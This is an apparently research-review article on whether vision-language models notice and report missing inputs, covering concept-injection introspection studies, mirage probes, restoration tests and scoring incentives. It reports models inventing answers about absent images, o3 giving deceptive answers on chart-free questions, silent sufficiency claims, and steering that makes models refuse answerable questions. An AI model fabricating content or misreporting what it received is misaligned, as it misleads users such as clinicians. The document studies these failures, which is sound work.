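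The direction that identifies missing information can also control whether a model answers. Two open models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions when the researchers added the direction at full strength, and on 19.4% when they subtracted it.

But adding the direction also made the models abstain on 95.2% of answerable questions. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction because it produced abstention, so it may represent the decision to abstain more than the detection of missing information. The two would be hard to tell apart in these models, because their prompt included an instruction to write "unanswerable" whenever the passage lacked the answer.

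Another problem is that answerable and unanswerable questions often differ in topic and style. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reduced this problem by using pairs of almost identical prompts. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, while "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" is clear. Other pairs contrasted real with fictional entities, and harmless with harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, directions from these matched pairs changed abstention more than directions from unrelated sets of questions, and random directions had no effect.

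Each of the three directions also affected the other kinds of abstention, so they share a component. The experiments are probably manipulating, in part, a general tendency to decline, since a harmful request does not lack any information. To isolate how a model detects a gap, researchers would have to remove the shared component and then check whether the remainder still affects requests with missing information, and only those.

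### Leaving out what a model can report

A model can also fail to report something because the task does not call for it, which has little to do with what registered. The rib-counting experiment in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* isolates such cases by counting an omission only if the same model mentioned the added object in the same image when told to describe everything. Among the images where the model mentioned the object under that open instruction, the gap is the share where it did not mention the object while counting ribs.

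This rule excludes objects that the model could not make out. GPT-4o, for example, never mentioned a yellow star on the lungs while counting ribs, but nearly always did when told to describe everything. The study also tested images without an added object, because a model that often reports non-existent objects would seem to detect the added ones. Under the open instruction, GPT-4o reported a non-existent object in 36% of these images, and the Anthropic models did so in 0–18%. Some of GPT-4o's correct reports may therefore have been lucky, but too few to explain the difference between the two instructions.

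The effect was just as strong with text. The study gave models 64 written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. But a narrow task does not make every model leave out important information. On a smaller set of 24 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 still mentioned the second finding 96% of the time when the prompt explicitly forbade it to.

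Reply length may also matter. When asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the models wrote about 190 characters on average, compared with 1,770 for the open instruction, and almost never mentioned the second finding. With three questions, the replies were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, though the OpenAI models still left it out. Short or fixed formats may similarly make models less likely to report missing inputs. Guo and colleagues' agents disclosed more tool failures when they no longer had to answer in a fixed format.

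The experiment distinguishes an inability to detect the object from a failure to report it during a particular task. It does not show that the object registered while the model was counting, because the study did not examine the models' activations. The usual design of vision-language models provides some indirect evidence that it did. As Veikherman and colleagues point out, the image tokens in most current models come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. If the tested models work this way, the image tokens held the same information about the star under both instructions, and the difference arose later, when the model processed the question and wrote its reply.

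The same method could separate the two failures for missing inputs. Researchers could give Pixtral a black picture with a question and ask it either to answer in one word or to point out anything wrong with the picture before answering. If it reported the black picture only under the second instruction, the answers it usually invents would reflect a failure to report. Researchers could then probe the token just before the answer to check whether the signal is equally strong under both instructions. *Mirage Probes* has already used probes for a related problem, recognising mirage answers from a model's activations.

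## Can a model tell what it was given from what it generated?

If a model mistakes its own description of a missing X-ray for the X-ray itself, it will find no mismatch between the request and the input, so it will have no reason to report that the X-ray is missing. Avoiding this error requires reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish content it was given from content it generated.

Generated content can be text the model has already written or a concept active inside the network, such as "fracture". The text stays in the conversation, usually in a turn labelled as the model's own. The concept has no label, and it can shape an answer before the model has written any of it. Researchers rarely know which concepts are active in a model, so they study this second form by inserting a concept themselves.

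### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this method, also called thought injection, in text-only experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. To inject the concept "bread", a researcher does the following:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request with other words. The result is a direction that represents bread.
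2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer while the model answers.

A trial counts as a success only if the model reports a thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. The best Claude models succeeded in 20% of trials, which is more impressive than it sounds because none of the standard models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Models usually didn't notice weak injections, while with very strong ones the concept dominated the answer. After a strong injection of "dust", one model replied as if it could see dust, mentioning "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust".

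Lindsey also tested whether models keep injected concepts apart from text. While a model read a sentence, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models got both right at rates well above chance, so the injection did not simply overwrite the text.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote Claude Opus 4.1's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. If Lindsey also injected the concept of "bread" into its activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for using it. Injecting the concept only after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, and a researcher can make that answer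 wrong by changing them.

A model may detect an injection without knowing where the concept came from. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often labelled these trials as injections too. They could not tell the prompts from the injections even when "manipulated text" was one of the options. Their reports may mean only that they detected something unusual. Lederman and Mahowald found that when a large Qwen model detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever they had injected.

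A model may detect an injection even when it denies one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model that denied injections, though these signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma-3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

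### Seen or thought?

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to vision-language models. The researchers showed each model either a plain grey picture or a picture of an object, and in some trials they injected the concept of a different object. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and identify that thought.

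If *h* is the list of activations at one token and *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, the injection replaces *h* with

*h* + α‖*h*‖*v*.

At α = 0.2, the added pattern is one-fifth as large as the original activations. In the main experiment, the researchers added it only where the model writes its answer, leaving the picture and question untouched. A fully correct reply reports an injection, names the concept as the injected thought, and does not list it as seen.

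| Model | Reports an injection | Fully correct, grey picture | Fully correct, another object visible | Reports the concept as seen, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
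| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 48.7% |

Only Gemma identified injected concepts reliably. It reported an injection in three of 972 trials without one (0.3%). An injected concept could also appear in an answer without the model detecting the injection, so the researchers asked for "the first single word that comes to your mind" under the same injection. Gemma gave the exact concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. LLaVA could not follow the single-word instruction, and the remaining models did no better when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word.

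Gemma's reports of where a concept came from were much less stable. At α = 0.1 it never listed the injected concept as something it saw, but at α = 0.4 it did so in 51% of trials. When the prompt omitted the sentence "An injected thought is separate from the image you are shown", fully correct replies fell to 10% and reports of seeing the concept rose to 65%. Fully correct replies fell to zero when the prompt asked about the injection before asking what the model saw.

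A visible object had nearly as large an effect, and photographs gave much the same result as generated pictures. The drop to 2.7% occurred at the layer where injection worked best with a grey picture. At a slightly earlier layer, Gemma detected injections just as often with an object in view, and in 9% of trials it correctly reported both the object and the injected thought, such as seeing a laptop and thinking of an airplane. A picture does not always block these reports, but Gemma was never good at reporting both correctly.

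The models also reported injected thoughts when there were none. InternVL did so for 150 of 151 pictures, often naming a word associated with the picture, such as "happy" for a dog. Gemma did so for 93% of pictures when the researchers reworded the prompt.

To find out when the visible object interferes, the researchers replaced the activations of its image tokens with those of a grey picture, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 15 of 62 brought fully correct replies back to 33.3%. Starting at layer 25 or later did not help, and Gemma then reported seeing the injected concept in 69–77% of trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the early layers establish that something is visible, and the injected concept then supplies its identity. If so, a model could correctly detect that a picture is present but invent its content, though they did not measure this detection directly.

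### Injected objects in captions

The same confusion affects ordinary descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while injecting an object that was not in them. Without the injection, no caption mentioned the object. When they injected it where the model writes its answer, 5% of captions mentioned it at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. They also built a visual direction from the model's activations for pictures of the object. When they added this direction to the image tokens, 87% of captions mentioned the object. In one example, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

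The 87% figure is weaker evidence of confusion about sources than the 42% figure. Adding the typical pattern of a pizza to every image token comes close to editing the photograph, and later layers may have little basis for telling the result from a real pizza. In the trials behind the 42% figure, the image tokens were intact. But when the researchers asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma said yes only 12–19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection, and unrelated injections caused similar increases. Tests that use only yes-or-no questions would therefore miss most of the effect.

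Gemma could sometimes detect that something was wrong at the image tokens. Random patterns there led it to report an injected thought in up to 46% of trials, but it almost never reported one for a visual direction, which made sense as part of a picture.

*Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers gave 11 models a picture with a caption that did not match it, and asked what was in one or the other. The best models were almost always right. The researchers then swapped the markers, so that the word "Caption" came before the picture and the image marker came before the caption. The three models they tested this way could still report what was in the picture, but were near chance on the caption. The models seem to recognise image content mostly by its own characteristics rather than by its marker. A model could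 then treat an internal pattern that resembles image content as if it came from a real image.

Human reality monitoring may work in a similar way. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people judge the source of a memory partly by its qualities, such as how much sensory detail it has, so they can mistake something they vividly imagined for something they perceived.

### Recognising a mirage from activations

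Injection shows what a model does with content that a researcher supplies, while *Mirage Probes*, by Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, looks for traces of content that the model supplies itself. It tests whether a probe can recognise an answer that does not depend on the picture, even when the picture is present.

Nobody can see from such an answer whether the model used the picture, so the researchers ran each question with and without it and compared the two responses:

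- The answer counts as mirage-like if both responses reach the same conclusion in similar words (a cosine similarity between their word counts above 0.7).
- It counts as non-mirage-like if the response without the picture says that the picture is missing or that the model cannot answer.
- The researchers left out everything else as ambiguous.

A probe trained on these labels might learn only which topics or phrasings go with mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. If the five versions produced answers of both kinds, the researchers paired one of each, so that both answers in a pair had the same picture and nearly the same question. As a further check, they trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the answers alone.

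The table gives accuracies for probes trained on these pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time. The last column is for probes whose input is the difference between the activations with and without the picture.

| Model and test set | Words of the answer | Activations with the picture | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
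| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The highest accuracies are the least informative because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the picture, and the difference probes use activations from that same run. In the non-mirage cases, the model wrote that the picture was missing or that it could not answer, so the probes may simply detect that response.

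The probes in the middle column avoid this problem, but several of their leads over the word classifier are small. The researchers tried several ways of averaging activations over tokens and reported the best one, which slightly inflates the probes' scores. The radiology results are the most convincing, with the probes leading by 13 percentage points for both models.

A deeper weakness is that the labelling rule is based on what a model does without the picture, which is only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer with it. Suppose a model reads an X-ray correctly and answers that there is no pneumonia. If it would have guessed the same thing in similar words without the X-ray, the rule labels the correct reading mirage-like. Conversely, a model that admits when a picture is missing might still ignore one it receives.

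### Textual habit or a false internal image?

*Mirage Probes* proposes that some answers come from textual habit and others from a false internal image. Removing telltale wording from training data and tests might stop the answers that come from habit, but not those that come from a false image.

The argument starts from the probes' better results on radiology questions. If one mechanism dominates there while the other test sets mix two, the radiology mirages would be easier to recognise. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the radiology questions that produced mirages needed the picture, compared with 50–58% in the other sets. The researchers also measured how much the wording helps, with an index

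PHI = log *p*(*a* | *Q*) − log *p*(*a* | *Q*₀),

where *a* is the correct answer, *Q* the question and *Q*₀ the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but −0.41 on the radiology questions, whose wording made the correct answer less likely. The researchers infer that the radiology mirages mostly come from false images.

That does not follow, because the index concerns the correct answer and a model's habitual answer can be wrong. A model that says "no" to every question about pneumonia would get a negative index on scans that show pneumonia, without forming any image. If the proposal were right, training separate probes on questions that seemed to need the picture and on those that did not should also have made mirages easier to recognise, but accuracy stayed at 58–61%. The researchers reply that people and models may need the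 picture for different questions.

The split is still a hypothesis. To get causal evidence for it, the researchers would have to find the supposed false image in the activations, remove it, and show that the answer changes for one kind of mirage but not the other.

### Remembering who supplied what

Once a model has written down something it made up, the conversation contains a record of who wrote it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models can use such a record. In some trials the model received two words and had to repeat the second, and in others it received one word and had to think of a second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had generated it.

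When the models were asked straight away whether a word had been supplied or was their own, they all recognised every word they had generated. When they were asked after a block of 10 or 20 word pairs, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Most could barely tell the two apart and tended to say that a word had been supplied, and people show a similar bias in such tasks. Only Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the two fairly well. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%, but it also made them more likely to copy supplied words wrongly.

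A tendency to credit its own words to the user would be the worst kind of error for a model that has invented an X-ray, because the model could then believe the user had supplied it. However, Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default limit on how much text the models could process. If that limit was too short for the longer conversations, the early words may have been cut off, and the models could only guess who had written them. The experiment should be repeated with a longer limit and current models.

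In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models internally mark text as their own. They placed the same text in a turn labelled as the model's, the user's or the system's, and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations were distinct when the text was in the model's own turn. Seven of those 13 could also say that they had written the text, and none of the other 12 could. Giving a user's message the activations that mark the model's own turn made models more likely to say they had written it, and the reverse change made them deny writing their own messages.

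This mark depends on the turn's label, regardless of who wrote the text. Even a reliable mark would not show whether an input is missing. A model that correctly identifies "the X-ray shows a hairline fracture" as its own text may still treat the sentence as evidence that it saw an X-ray. It also has to check whether the conversation contains a picture that supports the sentence.

### What this means for filling-in

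In the clinical account, filling-in requires both an internal image and a failure of reality monitoring. Gemma sometimes reported seeing an injected object when the picture was plain grey, which shows that reality monitoring can fail in a model. In more than a third of the trials, though, it correctly called the object a thought. As in Charles Bonnet syndrome, internal content is not enough on its own to produce a false report.

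The evidence that models produce such an image themselves is much weaker. In the injection experiments a researcher supplied the content, and no experiment has shown that a model asked about a missing X-ray forms anything like an image of one. After a failed upload there are no image tokens, so any image would have to form in the activations at the words of the question or the answer. Some mirages may involve no image at all. A model that reports no pneumonia because that is the usual answer is relying on general knowledge, more like the man who knew that spinach is green than the patient who saw an exercise book in place of a comb.

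The visual directions that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built could be used to test directly whether filling-in explains the mirage. Researchers could ask Gemma about an object in a picture that they never send, and check whether its activations point along the visual direction for that object before Gemma names it. They could then subtract that direction from the activations. If Gemma then answered that no picture had arrived, filling-in would be a good explanation. If it described a different object instead, the false image would have determined what Gemma described, but not whether it detected that the picture was missing.

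## Can a model say what the missing input would have changed?

A model that detects a missing X-ray still has to judge whether the X-ray matters. It can answer if the rest of the request is enough to determine the answer, but if the X-ray could change that answer, the user needs to know it is missing.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

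An 80-year-old with heart failure already has the two points needed to reach the threshold, so no further fact can change the verdict. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anything from one to four. The second patient's verdict is still open, even though that record lacks only two of the five facts and the 80-year-old's lacks three. Missing facts can change the verdict only when *L* < *θ* ≤ *H*, where *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest totals still possible and *θ* is the threshold.

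Watanabe and colleagues showed five models pairs of such records, based on 15 clinical scores, and asked which record in each pair contained enough information. The models chose wrongly in 34–43% of pairs without reasoning and 2–20% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to judge a record by how many relevant facts it contained. When the researchers added a relevant fact that still left the question open, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, even with reasoning on.

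*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models, which recognised that a problem lacked information but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many.

These problems have explicit rules, so a model can work out what a missing fact could change. When the missing input is an X-ray or a photograph, the model has to predict how it would interpret an image it has never seen.

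### The restoration test

Javadov and colleagues tested such predictions by supplying the missing input and checking whether the answer changed. For films, the test works like this:

1. The model receives a plot summary and names the film's genres.
2. In the same reply, it names the genres it would give if it also had the poster. It then chooses between "sufficient", meaning that the poster would not change its answer, and "insufficient", meaning that it would.
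3. In a separate run, the model receives both the plot and the poster and names the genres again.

The prompt states that the poster is missing, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can notice a gap. It measures only whether the model can judge how important the gap is.

Let *a* be the answer from one input, *â* the answer the model predicts it would give with both, and *b* the answer it actually gives with both. Then

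- predicted change is the share of cases in which *â* ≠ *a*,
- actual change is the share in which *b* ≠ *a*,
- the gap is actual change minus predicted change.

A silent sufficiency failure occurs when a model claims that its input is sufficient, but its answer changes once researchers restore the missing input.

Suppose a model reads the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, one of the films, and answers "mystery, science fiction" (the model's answers here are invented). It predicts that the poster would not change these genres and chooses "sufficient". Given both the plot and the poster, it answers "adventure, mystery, science fiction". The film counts as an actual change but not a predicted one, and as a silent sufficiency failure. The dataset lists exactly those three genres, so the poster improved the answer, but the scoring ignores the improvement and would be the same if the poster had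 led the model to add "horror" instead.

### Ten models and four tasks

The researchers tested eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, along with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In addition to the films, there were three other tasks:

- deciding whether a function is even, odd or neither, from its formula and its graph
- finding the maximum flow through a network, from a table of capacities and a drawing
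- answering multiple-choice questions about a street scene, from two sets of three car cameras

Ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input to withhold make 80 settings. The table gives the median for each task.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Claimed "insufficient" | Share of those claims that were right | Share of changes the model had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
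| Functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| Networks | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |

Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers at all.

The gap overstates the failure, however, because a model can predict that its answer will change without being able to predict the new answer. Suppose that three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and that the missing input will show which is correct. The model should choose the 40% answer now and predict that it will change that answer in 60% of such cases. But the 40% answer is still the best single prediction of its final answer. A model with perfect knowledge of its own behaviour would therefore have a predicted change of 0% and an actual change of 60%.

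The choice between "sufficient" and "insufficient" is better evidence because it avoids this problem: a model that expects a 60% chance that its answer will change should choose "insufficient". The models did badly on this too. On films, the median model had flagged only 13.9% of the answers that changed, and the other 86.1% were silent sufficiency failures. Neither model size nor model family eliminated these failures. The proprietary models had both the highest share of flagged changes in any film setting (77.8%) and the lowest (1.8%).

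Claims of insufficiency were usually right on both the film and driving questions, but this means much less for films. About 70% of all film answers changed, so claims made at random would have been right about 70% of the time. On the driving questions, random claims would have been right only about 29% of the time, so the actual claims were informative. However, a typical setting had only about nine claims across the 55 driving questions.

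The function and network tasks are different because the missing version of the input cannot change the correct answer. A drawing of a network, for example, contains the same information as the table of capacities. A model that calls the drawing sufficient is right about the data but may be wrong about its own ability to use it, because most of the models read drawings much less accurately than tables. In one setting, restoring the text changed 82% of the answers. Misreading the drawing and calling it sufficient is closer to anosognosia than failing to guess what a poster shows, because the model is overlooking its own weakness.

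People also overrate partial information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether two schools should merge. Those who read only one side's arguments rated their information as adequate as those who read both sides', and were slightly more confident. Of the one-side readers who then read the remaining arguments, about a third changed their recommendation. But nobody had told these readers that arguments were missing, whereas the models had exact information about what was missing.

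### Which input did the answer rest on?

Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. They compared these claims with the answers the models gave when they had only one input. An input counts as enough if it produces the same answer as both together.

On films, the models claimed in 48.8% of cases that the plot alone was enough and the poster alone was not, but it was true in 25.5% of cases. They claimed in 14.3% of cases that neither input was enough alone, when this was true in 38.0%. For networks, they overstated how often either version of a problem would do, claiming it in 88.3% of cases when it was true in 54.6%. On the driving questions, they understated how often either set of cameras would do, claiming it in 41.3% of cases when it was true in 59.3%.

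The models were much better at locating evidence. When a single camera shows the answer to a driving question, the question is labelled with that camera. When a model named one set of cameras as the basis for its answer, that set contained the labelled camera 97.3% of the time. A model can do this without insight into its own processing, because if it can see a truck blocking the lane, it can report which picture shows the truck. Naming the labelled camera also does not prove that the model's answer depended on that picture.

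A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to which inputs it used. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) added misleading text hints to problems that vision-language models could solve from the picture. Reasoning models mentioned the hints more often than ordinary models did, but their long explanations could still appear to rely on the picture when their answers followed the hint.

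### Did new evidence change the answers?

An answer might change for reasons unrelated to the restored input. In the main comparison, models answered from one input under a prompt that also asked for the self-assessment, but answered from both inputs under a plain prompt. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the open models, using the plain prompt both times. They also measured how many answers changed when they switched prompts but kept the same single input.

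| Task | Predicted change | Actual change, same plain prompt | Answers changed by the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 8.8% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Functions | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Networks | 0.0% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving | 0.9% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

Actual change still far exceeds predicted change, so the mixed prompts do not explain the gap. But switching prompts changed almost as many film answers as restoring the missing input did. The film answers may be unstable, and if so, the 70.1% is weak evidence of what a poster or plot contributes. Random sampling did not cause these changes, because the open models always chose their most probable next token, and repeated runs of one condition changed only one or two answers in 41.

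Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of new evidence from general sensitivity to a different input. They count changes from either cause, since the model mispredicted its own behaviour in both cases. That is a fair test of self-prediction but a weaker test of whether a model knows what it is missing. Adding a blank poster, or one from another film, would show how many answers change without useful evidence. The driving task gives some evidence that the added input was useful, because every model was more accurate with the set that contained the labelled camera, by a median of 27.9 percentage points.

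The strict scoring of films also affects the results, because one added genre counts as a change. The researchers rescored the open models' answers by overlap, which is the number of genres the two answers share divided by the number of distinct genres across both. The invented answers for *2001* have an overlap of two-thirds. When answers with an overlap of at least 0.75 counted as the same, actual change fell from 72.1% to 62.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, actual change was 22.1% and predicted change was 0.4%. Many of the changes were therefore small, but actual change still exceeded predicted change.

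Finally, the prompt may have discouraged the models from predicting a change. The researchers instructed them to repeat their genres if the poster would not alter them, and described this as "the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". When the researchers removed that sentence for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, while actual change was 68.8%.

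The cue therefore explains a substantial part of the film gap, but not all of it. Across four alternative wordings, actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four. For networks, no wording raised the median predicted change above zero. The figure is a poor estimate of how much a model knows about itself, because removing one sentence can triple it, but its direction is fairly secure.

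### Does reasoning help?

The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, because long reasoning often used up the output limit before the model answered. Only two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, completed enough replies with reasoning on for a fair comparison. Their median gap across the tasks was 42.1 percentage points without reasoning and 40.9 with it.

Reasoning did make these models more likely to call the poster insufficient when it was all they had. E2B did so for 56.7% of films, up from 5.9%, and E4B for 39.3%, up from 15.2%. The higher rates were more accurate overall, since restoring the plot changed 92.5% of E2B's answers and 83.6% of E4B's. But the models' claims were right only about two percentage points more often than flags placed at random, so there was little sign that they could tell which films needed the plot.

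This differs from the large improvement that Watanabe and colleagues found on clinical scores, where, unlike with a poster, a model can calculate how the missing facts could change the score. Larger models might still benefit more from reasoning, but this study does not test them.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models predict their own behaviour poorly even when no input is missing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 model configurations how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, with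 a correlation of 0.28. Reasoning improved some predictions about themselves, but it improved those about AI in general equally.

The evidence is better for explanations of a particular answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its answers to similar cases. The explanations closed 11–37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. Explanations written by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger. But 5–15% of the self-explanations misled every predictor.

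To say what a missing input would have changed, a model must predict how its answer would differ, which is harder than justifying an answer it has given. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models for the smallest edit to a case that would reverse their prediction. When models predicted income from a person's age and education, only 36.3% of the edits reversed the prediction. On house prices, telling one reasoning model to predict its own response to each edit raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling of model size raised the share of successful edits by 12 percentage points.

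Javadov and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could predict the changes better than the model. On films, someone who knew only the overall rate could have answered "insufficient" every time and been right in about 70% of cases. A rough calculation from the medians suggests that the models' own claims were right in little more than a third.

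## Can prompts, scoring and training get a model to flag a gap?

Reporting that an X-ray is missing is simpler than predicting what it would have changed, and training can make a model much better at it. When OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about charts, its o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time. GPT-5, which had been trained on incomplete tasks, did so 9% of the time. But a model can flag most gaps in one test and few in another, depending on the reply format and on how closely the gaps resemble those in its training.

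### Prompts that leave room for a flag

Some prompts require an output format that leaves no room for a model to flag a missing input. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counted how often a model still attempted an answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking at first seemed to invent answers more often than earlier models. OpenAI then noticed that some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and reported the results for those prompts separately.

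| Model | Attempted an answer, strict output rules | Attempted an answer, lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized the format over abstaining. GPT-5.1's equal rates support this because they suggest that neither group of questions is harder to decline. They also show that a model can break a strict format when it has nothing to report on. But the format explains only part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 attempted an answer more than half the time even under lenient rules.

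Explicitly allowing a model to abstain often helps, as it did when Dip and colleagues let agents answer "cannot be determined". But it doesn't work for every model. In *SalArt-VQA*, Claude Opus 4.6 usually did not choose the option stating that no image had arrived.

Models can also use the permission when the input is intact, as Ovis did with clean retinal photographs and Qwen2.5-Omni did with clean recordings. Developers who add such a line to a prompt therefore also need to test it on intact requests.

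Another approach is to have the model list its inputs before it answers, for example "Text: one question. Images: none." The rest of the answer can then draw on that line, much as models in *AbsenceBench* could draw on a marker for a deleted line. The nearest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who found that o3 gave far more correct answers when asked directly about a possible flaw than when unprompted. But if the model writes "Images: one X-ray" when no image was given, the false entry stays in the context and could support the mirage.

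The wording of an instruction can imply that the input exists. In the experiment by Asadi and colleagues, the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" raised mirage rates. It sounds cautious, but it implies that there is an image and doesn't cover what to do without one. A conditional instruction, such as "If no image has arrived, say so before answering", avoids that implication.

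### When does guessing pay?

Developers can also change what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only if *p* + *cp* > *c*, so a model that wants the highest score should answer only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

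With *c* = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the model's expected score, even a guess at the number on a licence plate it can't see. With *c* = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, *c* = 0 | Average score for answering, *c* = 3 | Best choice at *c* = 3 |
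|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | Abstain |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answer |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models in effect set *c* to zero by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses then scores at least as well as an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, so developers who compete on these tests have a reason to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions.

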